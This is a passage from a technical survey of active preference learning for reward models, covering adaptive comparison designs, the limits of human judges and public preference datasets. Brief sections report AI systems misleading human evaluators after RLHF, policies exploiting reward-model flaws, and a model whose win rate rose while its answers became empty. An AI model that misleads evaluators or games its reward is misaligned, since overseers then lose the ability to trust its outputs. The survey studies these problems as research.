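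If the linear model is correct, comparing two weak answers would be as informative as comparing two strong answers with the same difference in evidence. But readers may value extra evidence less when an answer already has plenty, and only votes on strong answers would show this.

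## Choosing the next pair from earlier answers

The best pairs to compare depend on the unknown rewards. In adaptive selection, an experimenter therefore collects some votes, estimates the rewards from them and uses the estimates to choose the next pairs.

Suppose a policy has answered a question in ten different ways and written two slightly different versions of each answer. Finding the best of the ten answers takes 500 votes, and finding the better version of any one answer takes another 1,000. If the comparisons are fixed in advance, they have to cover both versions of all ten answers, because any answer might be the best. That takes 10,500 votes. An adaptive experimenter finds the best answer first and then compares only its two versions, which takes 1,500 votes.

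Fiez and colleagues prove that a fixed design can need about $d$ times as many measurements as a design made for the true weights, where $d$ is the number of features. Their proof uses problems that get harder as a parameter $\gamma$ gets smaller. Leaving out constants, any fixed design needs $d/\gamma$ measurements for at least one possible set of weights, while a design made for the true weights never needs more than $d+1/\gamma$. With 20 features and $\gamma=0.001$, that is 20,000 measurements against 1,020.

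### Measuring in rounds

Their method, RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), comes close to the smaller number without knowing the weights. It starts with every item as a candidate for the best and repeats four steps:

1. Choose the design that estimates the differences between the remaining items most precisely, judged by the worst-estimated difference.
2. Collect enough measurements to bring the error in every such difference below a tolerance, which is 1/8 in the first round, 1/16 in the second and half as much again in each later round.
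3. Estimate the weights from this round's measurements alone.
4. Drop every item that trails another by more than the tolerance.

With high probability, every item left after the first round is within 1/4 of the best, and every item left after the second is within 1/8. The best item stays in because no other item's estimated lead over it can exceed the tolerance.

Halving the tolerance would take four times as many measurements if the design stayed the same. But each round leaves fewer differences to estimate, so the design can concentrate on those. In the test problem with an item and its near copy, suppose there are 50 features and the copy contains about 0.01 of the second feature. At the start, the worst-estimated difference has a variance of about 100 divided by the number of measurements. Once only the item and its copy remain, the variance falls to about 0.0001 divided by the number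 of measurements, because nearly all of them can go to the one feature that separates the two.

The total is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound for any method. In simulations of the near-copy problem, RAGE did about as well as an ideal design based on the true weights, and clearly better than a fixed design.

### The same method with votes

With votes, the information in each answer also depends on the unknown weights, through $p(1-p)$. Jun and colleagues therefore start RAGE with a burn-in phase that estimates the reward difference of every available pair to within 1. Burn-in must be long enough for the most predictable pair, so its length is proportional to $1/\kappa_0$, where $\kappa_0$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$. The experimenter needs a bound on $\kappa_0$ beforehand.

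Each later round uses the previous round's weights to calculate $p(1-p)$ and choose a design. The design has to separate the remaining items. It also has to keep the error small for every available pair, because otherwise the large-sample formula for the error may not hold. Jun and colleagues call this version RAGE-GLM.

The test used the shoe comparisons described earlier, with each attribute's fitted weight treated as the true one and new votes simulated. The goal was to find the best of about 3,000 shoes using 5,000 random pairs. The fixed design in the table also starts with burn-in.

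| Attribute | Votes with a fixed design | Votes with RAGE-GLM |
|---|---|---|
| open | 269 million | 91.7 million |
| comfortable | 8.54 million | 4.55 million |
| pointy | 238,000 | 238,000 |
| sporty | 229,000 | 229,000 |

Adaptation reduced the number of votes by a factor of 2.9 for "open" and 1.9 for "comfortable". It did not reduce the number for the other two attributes, where the best shoe had a clear lead and burn-in alone was enough to find it. A simplified version that reuses votes from earlier rounds needed 3.34 million votes for "comfortable".

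These vote counts are far too large for human judges. The largest came from requiring the single best shoe for openness, whose lead was only about 0.0001. Fiez and colleagues point out that RAGE can easily stop early with an item close enough to the best. But even the easy attributes took over 200,000 votes, because the burn-in formula is cautious. Most developers would not collect that many votes to get the guarantee, so they are more likely to borrow the idea of dropping clear losers than the exact procedure.

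### Which pair is most worth a vote

RAGE ignores any difference that can't affect which item is best. A reward model may need to rank many outputs, so other selection rules are designed for broader goals. Suppose we have these estimates for four pairs, with a confidence interval for each lead.

| Pair | Estimated lead | Interval | Half-width minus estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
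| 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule that reduces overall uncertainty selects pair 1, which has the widest interval. Votes on that pair may improve the weights, but we already know which output is better. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule in machine learning, selects pair 4 because it has the smallest estimated lead, although that lead is already known quite precisely. If only the outputs in pair 3 could still be the best, RAGE would choose votes that help determine which of those two is better.

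Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to order every pair correctly. Their rule selects the pair whose interval must shrink the most to exclude zero, which is the pair with the largest value in the last column. Here, that is pair 2.

The paper gives an example with $d$ pairs, each of which depends on a different feature. All the leads are 1 except one, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that always picks the widest interval needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ votes, because it divides them almost equally among the pairs. The paper's rule stops asking about a pair once the order is clear and needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ votes. With 20 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these formulas give 2,000 votes for the first rule and 120 for the second.

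Zhao and Jun also analyze a more elaborate method that works in rounds, like RAGE. It chooses the design that minimizes the largest ratio of a pair's variance to its squared lead, and drops pairs as their order becomes clear. Apart from logarithmic factors and some overhead that includes the initial votes, the number of votes it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum. The constant grows with the largest reward difference in any pair, from about 3 when that difference is 3 to about 19 when it is 5.

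The simple rule was tested on the HH-RLHF comparisons. The reward model was a linear layer on top of fixed features from Gemma 2 2B, and each method chose pairs in batches of 50. The five baselines were random selection, uncertainty sampling, the widest-interval rule, D-optimal design and selective sampling. Selective sampling goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose ranking is still in doubt.

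Over 50 runs, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the proposed rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained with any baseline. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This makes sense because D-optimal design favors pairs whose reward difference is poorly known, which helps most at the start, while uncertainty sampling looks for pairs the model scores almost equally, and those scores are only a useful guide once the model's weights are roughly right.

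Zhao and Jun then used the reward models for best-of-8 sampling. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the picks. They reported their method's extra gain over each baseline as a percentage of that baseline's gain over a random pick. On average, their method did better than all five baselines with both scoring models and at all three vote budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. No person judged these answers, so only the first test shows better agreement with people.

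The third test used 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had a clear winner, and the other 40 were close and differed from one another mostly in a single direction. The round-based method settled the order of more pairs than any baseline after both 10,048 and 20,000 votes. Uncertainty sampling did much worse because it kept selecting the close pairs, so the votes gave little information about the other directions.

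Getting every pair in the right order can waste votes too. In the example with 20 pairs, about 100 of the 120 votes go to the pair with a lead of 0.1, where a mistake would lower the reward by only 0.1. If the reward model will be used to pick good outputs, those votes may be more useful on other comparisons.

The best rule can also depend on how noisy the judges are. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules in simulations of teachers ranking students' work. A rule based on how uncertain each pair's result was worked best with low or moderate noise. With the most noise, a different rule gave better rankings. It chose the pair whose next vote was expected to most increase the spread of the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty.

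### Asking about what the policy writes next

These rules choose among outputs that already exist. If none of the outputs proposes a trial, selecting among them can't show what a trial is worth. Developers can also change which outputs are available. They fit a reward model to the votes so far, train the policy on its scores, sample new outputs from the policy and send them to judges. They then add the new votes to the data and repeat.

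The loop lets judges directly compare outputs that the reward model would otherwise have to score by extrapolation. In the example with section headings, no number of votes on 3 headings against 2 could distinguish a reward that keeps rising from one that peaks at 5 headings. Suppose the first round of training leads the policy to write 9 headings, and judges compare such an answer with one that has 3. The answer with 9 headings wins 99.8% of the votes if the reward keeps rising, but only 8% if it peaks at 5, so a few votes are enough to tell the two rewards apart.

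The correction works better for features the reward model overrates than for those it underrates. If the model overrates proposals for a trial, the policy learns to add them, and judges can vote them down. But the policy learns to leave them out if the model underrates them, so judges never see the pairs that would correct the score.

Some deliberate exploration helps with this. The method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) draws random feature weights in each round, varying them more in directions that earlier votes have measured poorly. It trains a policy on those weights and compares the policy's behavior with that of the previous one. Because the weight on an unmeasured feature varies widely, some policies will produce behavior with that feature. A second version collects a batch of such pairs and uses optimal design to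 choose which ones to show people. It performed comparably with far fewer queries.

Policies can also be trained to write informative comparisons. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) does this for an image generator that has to learn one user's taste. Several policies write the image prompts and are optimized to make the user's choices as informative as possible about the user's reward weights. The method needed fewer queries than random selection, but the users were simulated, in some tests by GPT-4.1-mini. It calculates the design before any votes come in, so it doesn't adapt to earlier answers.

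### Sampling on either side of the current policy

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, ask how a policy should generate pairs while it is being trained with DPO, which treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward model. Half the time, their method samples both answers from the current policy $\pi_\theta$, as usual. Otherwise it samples one answer from each of

$$\pi^+\propto\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi^-\propto\pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta},$$

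where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training. The first goes a little further in the direction training has already taken, and the second goes part of the way back. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in the experiments, each moves the log-probabilities by a tenth of the change made so far.

A vote's information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so under ordinary sampling, lopsided pairs contribute less to learning. The exact version of the method cancels this loss by making the chance of generating a pair proportional to its usual chance times $1/(p(1-p))$, with $p$ taken from the current reward estimate. Feng and colleagues prove that each training step then points, to a first approximation, in the direction that most increases the true reward minus the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

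They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the HH-RLHF prompts, with the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B in place of human labelers. All methods started from the same policy after one round of ordinary training. The table shows the results of the next round. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and the overall score is the reward minus 0.1 times the distance.

| How the pairs were generated | Reward | Distance | Overall score |
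|---|---|---|---|
| both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| best and worst of eight, by the policy's own scores | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| one from the current policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Feng and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a saving of over 40% in annotation and computation. The saving in annotation is more convincing than the saving in computation, because PILAF needs an average of three passes through a language model to generate a pair, compared with two for ordinary sampling. Using 40% fewer pairs therefore reduces the computation needed to generate them by only 10%.

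When the policy trained on new labels after every step, PILAF again scored best overall, at −6.42, compared with −6.77 for the best and worst of eight and −7.11 for ordinary sampling.

The same reward model produced the labels and the final scores, so a policy that learned to exploit a flaw in that model would have appeared to improve. The simulated labels also followed the Bradley–Terry formula, whereas human judges make mistakes that don't fit it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs tests with people and larger models.

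### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive selection in the same kind of loop and found almost no benefit. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. In every step, the current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers chose which pairs to label either at random or with an active rule. The active rule selected the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain and then, from those prompts, the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward.

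The next table shows how often the trained models beat their starting versions on harmlessness, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
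| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection did avoid the large accuracy losses that random pairs caused in some runs. With two other reward models as judges, Gemma 2B's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with the other when pairs were random, but hardly changed with active selection. Active selection also had much higher average win rates in these cases, but the win rates are not trustworthy. In one example, Gemma's answers shrank until all 16 sampled answers were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%.

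Each cycle of labeling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra time is hard to justify. Their argument is strong when a machine supplies the labels, but human judgments cost much more than a few minutes of computing, so a rule that saved many of them could still be worth using.

The choice of rule may explain part of the failure. When a pair has a large estimated difference, we can usually predict the result already. *ActiveDPO* (2025) describes the same weakness in an earlier rule of this type. It explains that such pairs are useful at first, when the reward estimates are poor and confident mistakes are common, but that later the estimates are mostly right and the votes only confirm them. Zhao and Jun's rule avoids these pairs, but Oh and colleagues didn't test it or any rule that seeks varied pairs.

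Evidence from real human labels is also discouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces an active method for learning rewards in simulated control tasks. With artificial, error-free labels, it matched or beat other methods on most of 12 tasks but did very badly on two. When the labels came from many crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the workers' preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random pairs. The new method assumes a single judge, so disagreement between the workers may have misled it. According to *ActiveDPO*, all active methods should perform about the same on very noisy data.

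Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own answers are already so informative that random pairs are good enough. This fits the theory, because a selection rule can only change how often each available pair is judged, and when outputs are similar, judging every pair equally often is already close to the best design. Random pairs are a worse choice if the important difference is rare in the pool. If a feature appears in one answer in 100, only about 2% of random pairs will have one answer with it and one without. None of these experiments tested whether active selection helps a reward model judge outputs that are much better than those in the pool.

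The selection rule may also matter less than how often developers refresh the pool. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes different rules easier to test, because researchers can swap the rule and keep everything else the same. For each batch of prompts, the pipeline estimates a range for every answer's reward, selects two answers per prompt, collects a preference between them and retrains the reward model.

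### Why adaptive results can look too reliable

Schools have used adaptive comparisons to grade essays, and researchers there found a problem that applies to reward models too. The usual measure of quality in this field is scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in estimated scores that is not due to error:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance of the estimated scores}-\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}.$$

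If the scores have a variance of 1 and the average squared error is 0.3, the reliability is 0.7. In a 2015 simulation study, Tom Bramley found that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* also attributes the inflation to the adaptive part of the algorithm.

Suppose all the essays are equally good and every vote is a coin toss. An essay that wins eight of its ten votes against average opponents gets an estimated score of log(8/2), or about 1.4. An adaptive scheme pairs essays that seem equally good, so a lucky essay tends to meet other lucky essays. If its opponents had scores of 1, the same eight wins would give it a score of 2.4. Unlucky essays drift down in the same way. The scores spread out although the essays are equally good, and under the formula much of that spread counts as real differences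 in quality.

A better fitting method can reduce the problem. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reanalyzes a follow-up study by Bramley and Vitello, in which judges compared 150 English exam essays under adaptive and random schemes. It found strong signs that the original estimates were biased because the fitting method didn't penalize extreme scores enough, especially with adaptive pairs.

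The measure still has some use. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 26 assessments in which it closely matched the agreement between separate halves of the judging group, and another of 101 datasets with similar results. But a developer who chooses pairs adaptively shouldn't rely on it alone. Cambridge Assessment's *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, a summary of Bramley's report, calls for ways of calculating reliability that avoid this bias.

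Confidence intervals have a related problem, because the usual formula assumes that the choice of pairs didn't depend on the votes. Suppose a rule drops an output if it loses its first two votes, and otherwise collects two more. An output exactly as good as its opponent should win half its votes, but its average share under this rule is 44%, because later votes tend to lower the share after a lucky start, while an output that loses its first two votes gets no more votes that could raise it. An interval that ignores the rule will miss the true value more often than it should.

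There are several remedies, and each costs votes:

- RAGE estimates the weights from the current round alone. Earlier votes influence which pairs it asks about, but not how it interprets the new answers.
- Zhao and Jun's round-based method ends by asking every question again. It fits the final reward model only to the new answers, which doubles the number of votes after the initial phase.
- Some confidence intervals remain valid under adaptive selection. Jun and colleagues note that these are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Making them as narrow as the ordinary ones could take $d$ times as many votes, which might cancel the whole benefit of adapting.
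- Jayasinghe and colleagues choose some pairs at random throughout, which lets them prove that their estimates approach the true rewards as votes accumulate.

Developers who only need to know whether the reward model works can use a simpler check, which is to reserve some votes on random pairs of the current policy's outputs for testing. They need new test pairs each round, because a reward model that ranked the last policy's outputs correctly may misrank the next one's.

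## What human judges can tell apart

All the designs so far rely on people usually preferring the better of two outputs. To teach a reward model about outputs better than any demonstration, people must be able to recognize the better output even when they could not have produced either one. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that checking work is easier than producing it, even in academic research. Experiments partly support this, but human judges also make mistakes that can't be corrected by changing which pairs they compare.

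### Judging work one could not produce

Some early evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which used RLHF to train policies that summarize Reddit posts. After a correction for length, people preferred the largest policy's summaries to those by the posts' authors about 65% of the time. Before that correction, people preferred a smaller policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that only imitated the human summaries.

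The human summaries were not hard to beat. In a test on news articles, the judges even preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. When the researchers examined 20 cases in which this preference was strong, they found good reasons for it. Thirteen of the summaries left out a key point, and ten added something that wasn't in the article.

Recent studies use harder tasks. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by their peers. On average, the tasks take a professional seven hours, and each comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

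In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing to compare short literary excerpts by AI models and by writers with the same training. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was imitating, these readers judged its excerpt better written 58% of the time. They could apparently recognize writing that was better than their peers', although there is no known correct answer to check their choices against.

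The models in both studies are now old, and stronger ones may be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites findings that larger models write outputs that are harder to criticize, and that oversight succeeds less often as the system being overseen gets stronger.

Human judges have the most trouble with close calls. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed 93% of the time when labeling texts that language models labeled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts the models disagreed on. People also sometimes change their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

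Judges who agree at these rates can still be well above chance. If each judge independently picks the better output with probability $p$, and all pairs are equally hard, two judges agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 71% then means that each judge is right 82% of the time, and agreement of 60% means that each is right 72% of the time. But judges who share a mistake also agree, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that they are right.

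### Random and systematic errors

To measure accuracy, we need tasks with known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. More careful raters had already labeled these sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five workers was right 80.6% of the time.

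If the errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority vote of five workers would have been right about 90% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on certain sentences. When most workers would misjudge a sentence, adding more workers makes a wrong majority more likely.

Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose judges overvalue one feature, such as length, by $b$. They then vote as if the weights were $w+be$, where $e$ has a 1 for length and 0 for every other feature. If the target contrast is $t=a_1v_1+\dots+a_mv_m$, unlimited votes give the estimate

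$$\sum_k a_k\,(w+be)\cdot v_k \;=\; w\cdot t+b\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the new output's length minus that of the best demonstration. The error is $b\Delta$, so it grows with the distance from the demonstrations. It doesn't depend on which pairs people compared, so even direct votes between the new output and the best demonstration have the same error.

If the design's variance is $V/n$, the expected squared error is approximately

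$$b^2\Delta^2+\frac{V}{n}.$$

A better design lowers $V$, and more votes raise $n$, but neither changes the first term.

For example, suppose judges overvalue every extra 100 words by 0.2. If the better of two demonstrations leads by 1 and is 100 words longer, it wins 77% of the votes instead of 73%, which few developers would notice. But a new output that is 1,500 words longer than the best demonstration gets a score 3 too high, so it looks better by 1 when it is worse by 2. With the variance of 36/n from the example with three demonstrations, an error of 0.2 outweighs the random error after 900 votes.

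*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective puzzles to measure systematic errors in human judgment. Each of 369 people read a debate between two AI systems that accused different suspects. Changing how one side argued, without changing the evidence in the story, moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only changes that swayed at least one AI judge, so everyday differences in style may have less effect.

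Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Experimenters can easily handle an order effect in paired comparisons by showing each pair in both orders and adding a term for order to the model. Length and confidence are harder because they are properties of the outputs.

Training a policy on the resulting scores may make these errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. People were wrong 31.3% of the time about programs the model wrote before reinforcement learning and 45.7% of the time about those it wrote afterwards, although the programs had hardly improved.

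However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in this study. In its other task, answering questions about a story, the software cut the stories so short that at least 86% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model never received the stories. With full stories and a newer model, training raised true accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer exploited the reward model. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human tests. Wen and colleagues' results show that such outputs can fool people, but not that ordinary training produces them.

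*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes left after optimization are mostly those human reviewers are least likely to catch. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that people may be wrong about few ordinary questions but about many of the unusual ones that trained systems lead to. It recommends collecting more samples to reduce random errors and asking different questions to avoid systematic ones. For instance, judges who overvalue length can compare answers of equal length. Their votes then give unbiased weights for the other features, but the weight on length has to come from another source.

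### When choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, but judges often want to declare one. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), judges called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between judges were cases where one called a tie and the other picked a winner. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports that an AI judge and human judges picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time when neither called a tie. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a difference matters rather than which output is better.

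Dropping ties barely harms the ranking. Suppose a judge's impression of the lead varies as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the judge calls a tie whenever that impression is between −1 and 1. In the remaining votes, a true lead of 1 looks like 1.4 and a true lead of 3 looks like 3.9. The leads grow by roughly similar proportions, so their order stays the same.

Differences too small to notice cause more trouble. Suppose ten versions of an answer are each 0.2 better than the last, and nobody can perceive a difference of 0.2. Judges will split 50–50 on every neighboring pair, so the estimated differences add up to zero instead of 1.8. More votes on the same pairs don't help, but comparing the first and last versions directly could reveal the difference. The answers in a pair therefore need to differ enough for judges to notice, even if a smaller difference would be statistically best.

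Choices can also be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 62% of the votes, the three estimated reward differences add up to about 1.5, but under the Bradley–Terry model they must add up to zero. With equal numbers of votes, the best fit gives all three outputs the same reward. A ring of comparisons can expose this problem, but a path or a star can't because it contains no loop.

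Majority preferences can be circular even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three outputs X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one.

People often disagree about writing because they value different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested AI models given only instructions and examples. The odds they report imply that the trained readers preferred the AI's writing in about 27% of comparisons, while 516 general readers preferred it in about 57%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that general readers often reward writing that flows well and is easy to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise attributes conflicting verdicts on AI writing to differences in what readers value.

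If we pool the two groups' votes, the result depends mainly on which group cast more. The developer has to decide whose taste the reward model should learn, because collecting more votes can't settle that.

Careless votes are another violation. If a fifth of all votes are random clicks, a lead of 1 looks like 0.8 and a lead of 3 looks like 1.8. The order within each pair stays the same, but estimates that combine the sizes of several leads are wrong, even with unlimited votes.

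### What helps judges

Experts usually agree with one another more than lay raters do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), both groups rated emotional-support replies on three qualities. Agreement among experts was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among lay raters it was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, on a slightly different measure. The average lay ratings agreed with the experts' averages better than lay raters agreed with one another, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. More lay votes can therefore recover part of what experts see, but probably not all of it.

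Spending more time on a comparison doesn't guarantee agreement, since the experts in GDPval spent over an hour on each one and still often disagreed. Practice seems to help, because Jain and colleagues' workers were noticeably more accurate in a later round.

Some forms of AI assistance help human judges. Jain and colleagues tested assistance on the sentences their fact-checking AI was least confident about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known science and technology, before and after AI systems argued about them. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

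| Kind of help | Source | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | Jain and colleagues | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| practice | Jain and colleagues | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| search results and quotations, when the AI was right | Jain and colleagues | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| search results and quotations, when the AI was wrong | Jain and colleagues | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| debate between two AI systems | Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% |
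| one AI system arguing for one answer | Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| debate, then a weighted vote of several judges | Carro and colleagues | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced a large gain, but even with it, individual judges did only slightly better than chance. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round debate. Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain in most settings when weaker language models acted as judges, so the result for people may not carry over to automated judging.

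Showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict was riskier than showing them its evidence. Seeing the reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate than they would have been alone. Once the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

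Critiques written by a model carry the same risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation may lead people to defer to the AI every time. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who read the same AI-written critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviews had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Reading the same critique may have made the reviewers agree more without making them more accurate, and any mistake in it could affect all four ratings.

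Another approach is to break a judgment into smaller ones. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked professional work against separate pass-or-fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time, far more than the experts in GDPval who compared whole pieces of work. However, the tasks were different, and raters would agree on about 58% of such criteria by chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), reducing a dispute to smaller, checkable points also made weaker judges more accurate, by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%. But people still have to choose the points and decide how much each one counts. If a list doesn't mention proposing a trial, work that proposes one gets no credit for it.

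Judges can also say how strongly they prefer an output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" judgments too inconsistent and tested models only on "much better" ones, which gives cleaner test labels. In training data, however, removing weak preferences would discard many evenly matched pairs, which are often the best ones for measuring trade-offs. It may be better to keep these pairs and fit a model that allows for different strengths of preference.

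Control pairs, whose answers the experimenter already knows, help measure both random and systematic errors. If judges choose the clearly worse output in 10% of very easy pairs, about 20% of their votes may be random clicks, since half of random clicks would be right by luck. To measure a systematic error such as a preference for length, the experimenter can add 100 empty words to a copy of an answer. If the padding should make no difference but the longer copy wins 55% of the votes, judges overvalue the added length by about 0.2 in log-odds, and the experimenter can correct the fitted weight on length.

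Stiennon and colleagues ran a related check for changes over time. Most batches included comparisons between human summaries and summaries from the same starting model, and the share of votes for each stayed roughly constant.

Control pairs reveal only the errors an experimenter thinks to test for. They are also hard to make from outputs that nobody can evaluate with confidence, but the experimenter can plant a mistake in a strong output and ask judges to compare the altered version with the original. The experimenter then knows which version is better without knowing how good either one is. If judges can't tell the two versions apart, their votes on other strong outputs are unlikely to penalize that kind of mistake.

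## What current preference datasets leave out

Few teams choose their own comparisons. Human judgments are expensive to organize, and Lambert reports that many developers new to RLHF use AI judgments or a ready-made reward model instead. Others train on public datasets, whose creators have already decided which outputs to compare.

The simplest datasets have two answers per prompt. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a person chose the one they preferred (*Pref-CTRL*, 2026). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew each pair of answers from two different models in a pool of 17. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt, and developers usually pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Tülu 3 uses a similar method, with GPT-4o as the judge.

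The Skywork collections reuse existing pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) selected 80,000 pairs from open datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources into SynPref-40M.

On arena websites, visitors ask a question and vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 such conversations. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026.

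| Dataset | Source of outputs | How pairs arise | Pairs per prompt | Judges | Strongest sources, and their age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models | two answers to one conversation | 1 | crowd workers | early 2022; over 4 years |
| UltraFeedback | a pool of models | top-rated answer and a random lower one | usually 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, 2023; over 3 years |
| Tülu 3 | a pool of models | as in UltraFeedback | usually 1 | GPT-4o | models of 2024; about 2 years |
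| HelpSteer3 | 17 models | two different models | 1 | 3 to 5 people | Nemotron 4 340B and Mistral Large 2, 2024; over 2 years |
| Skywork 80K | open datasets | as in the sources | varies | people and AI models | models of 2024; about 2 years |
| SynPref-40M | over 40 public sources | as in the sources | varies | people, AI models and reward models | 2025 or earlier; at least a year |
| LMArena 140K | chatbots on the site | two sampled models | 1 | the visitor | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, 2025; over 16 months |
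| compar:IA | chatbots on the site | two anonymous models | 1 | the visitor | changes as the site adds votes |

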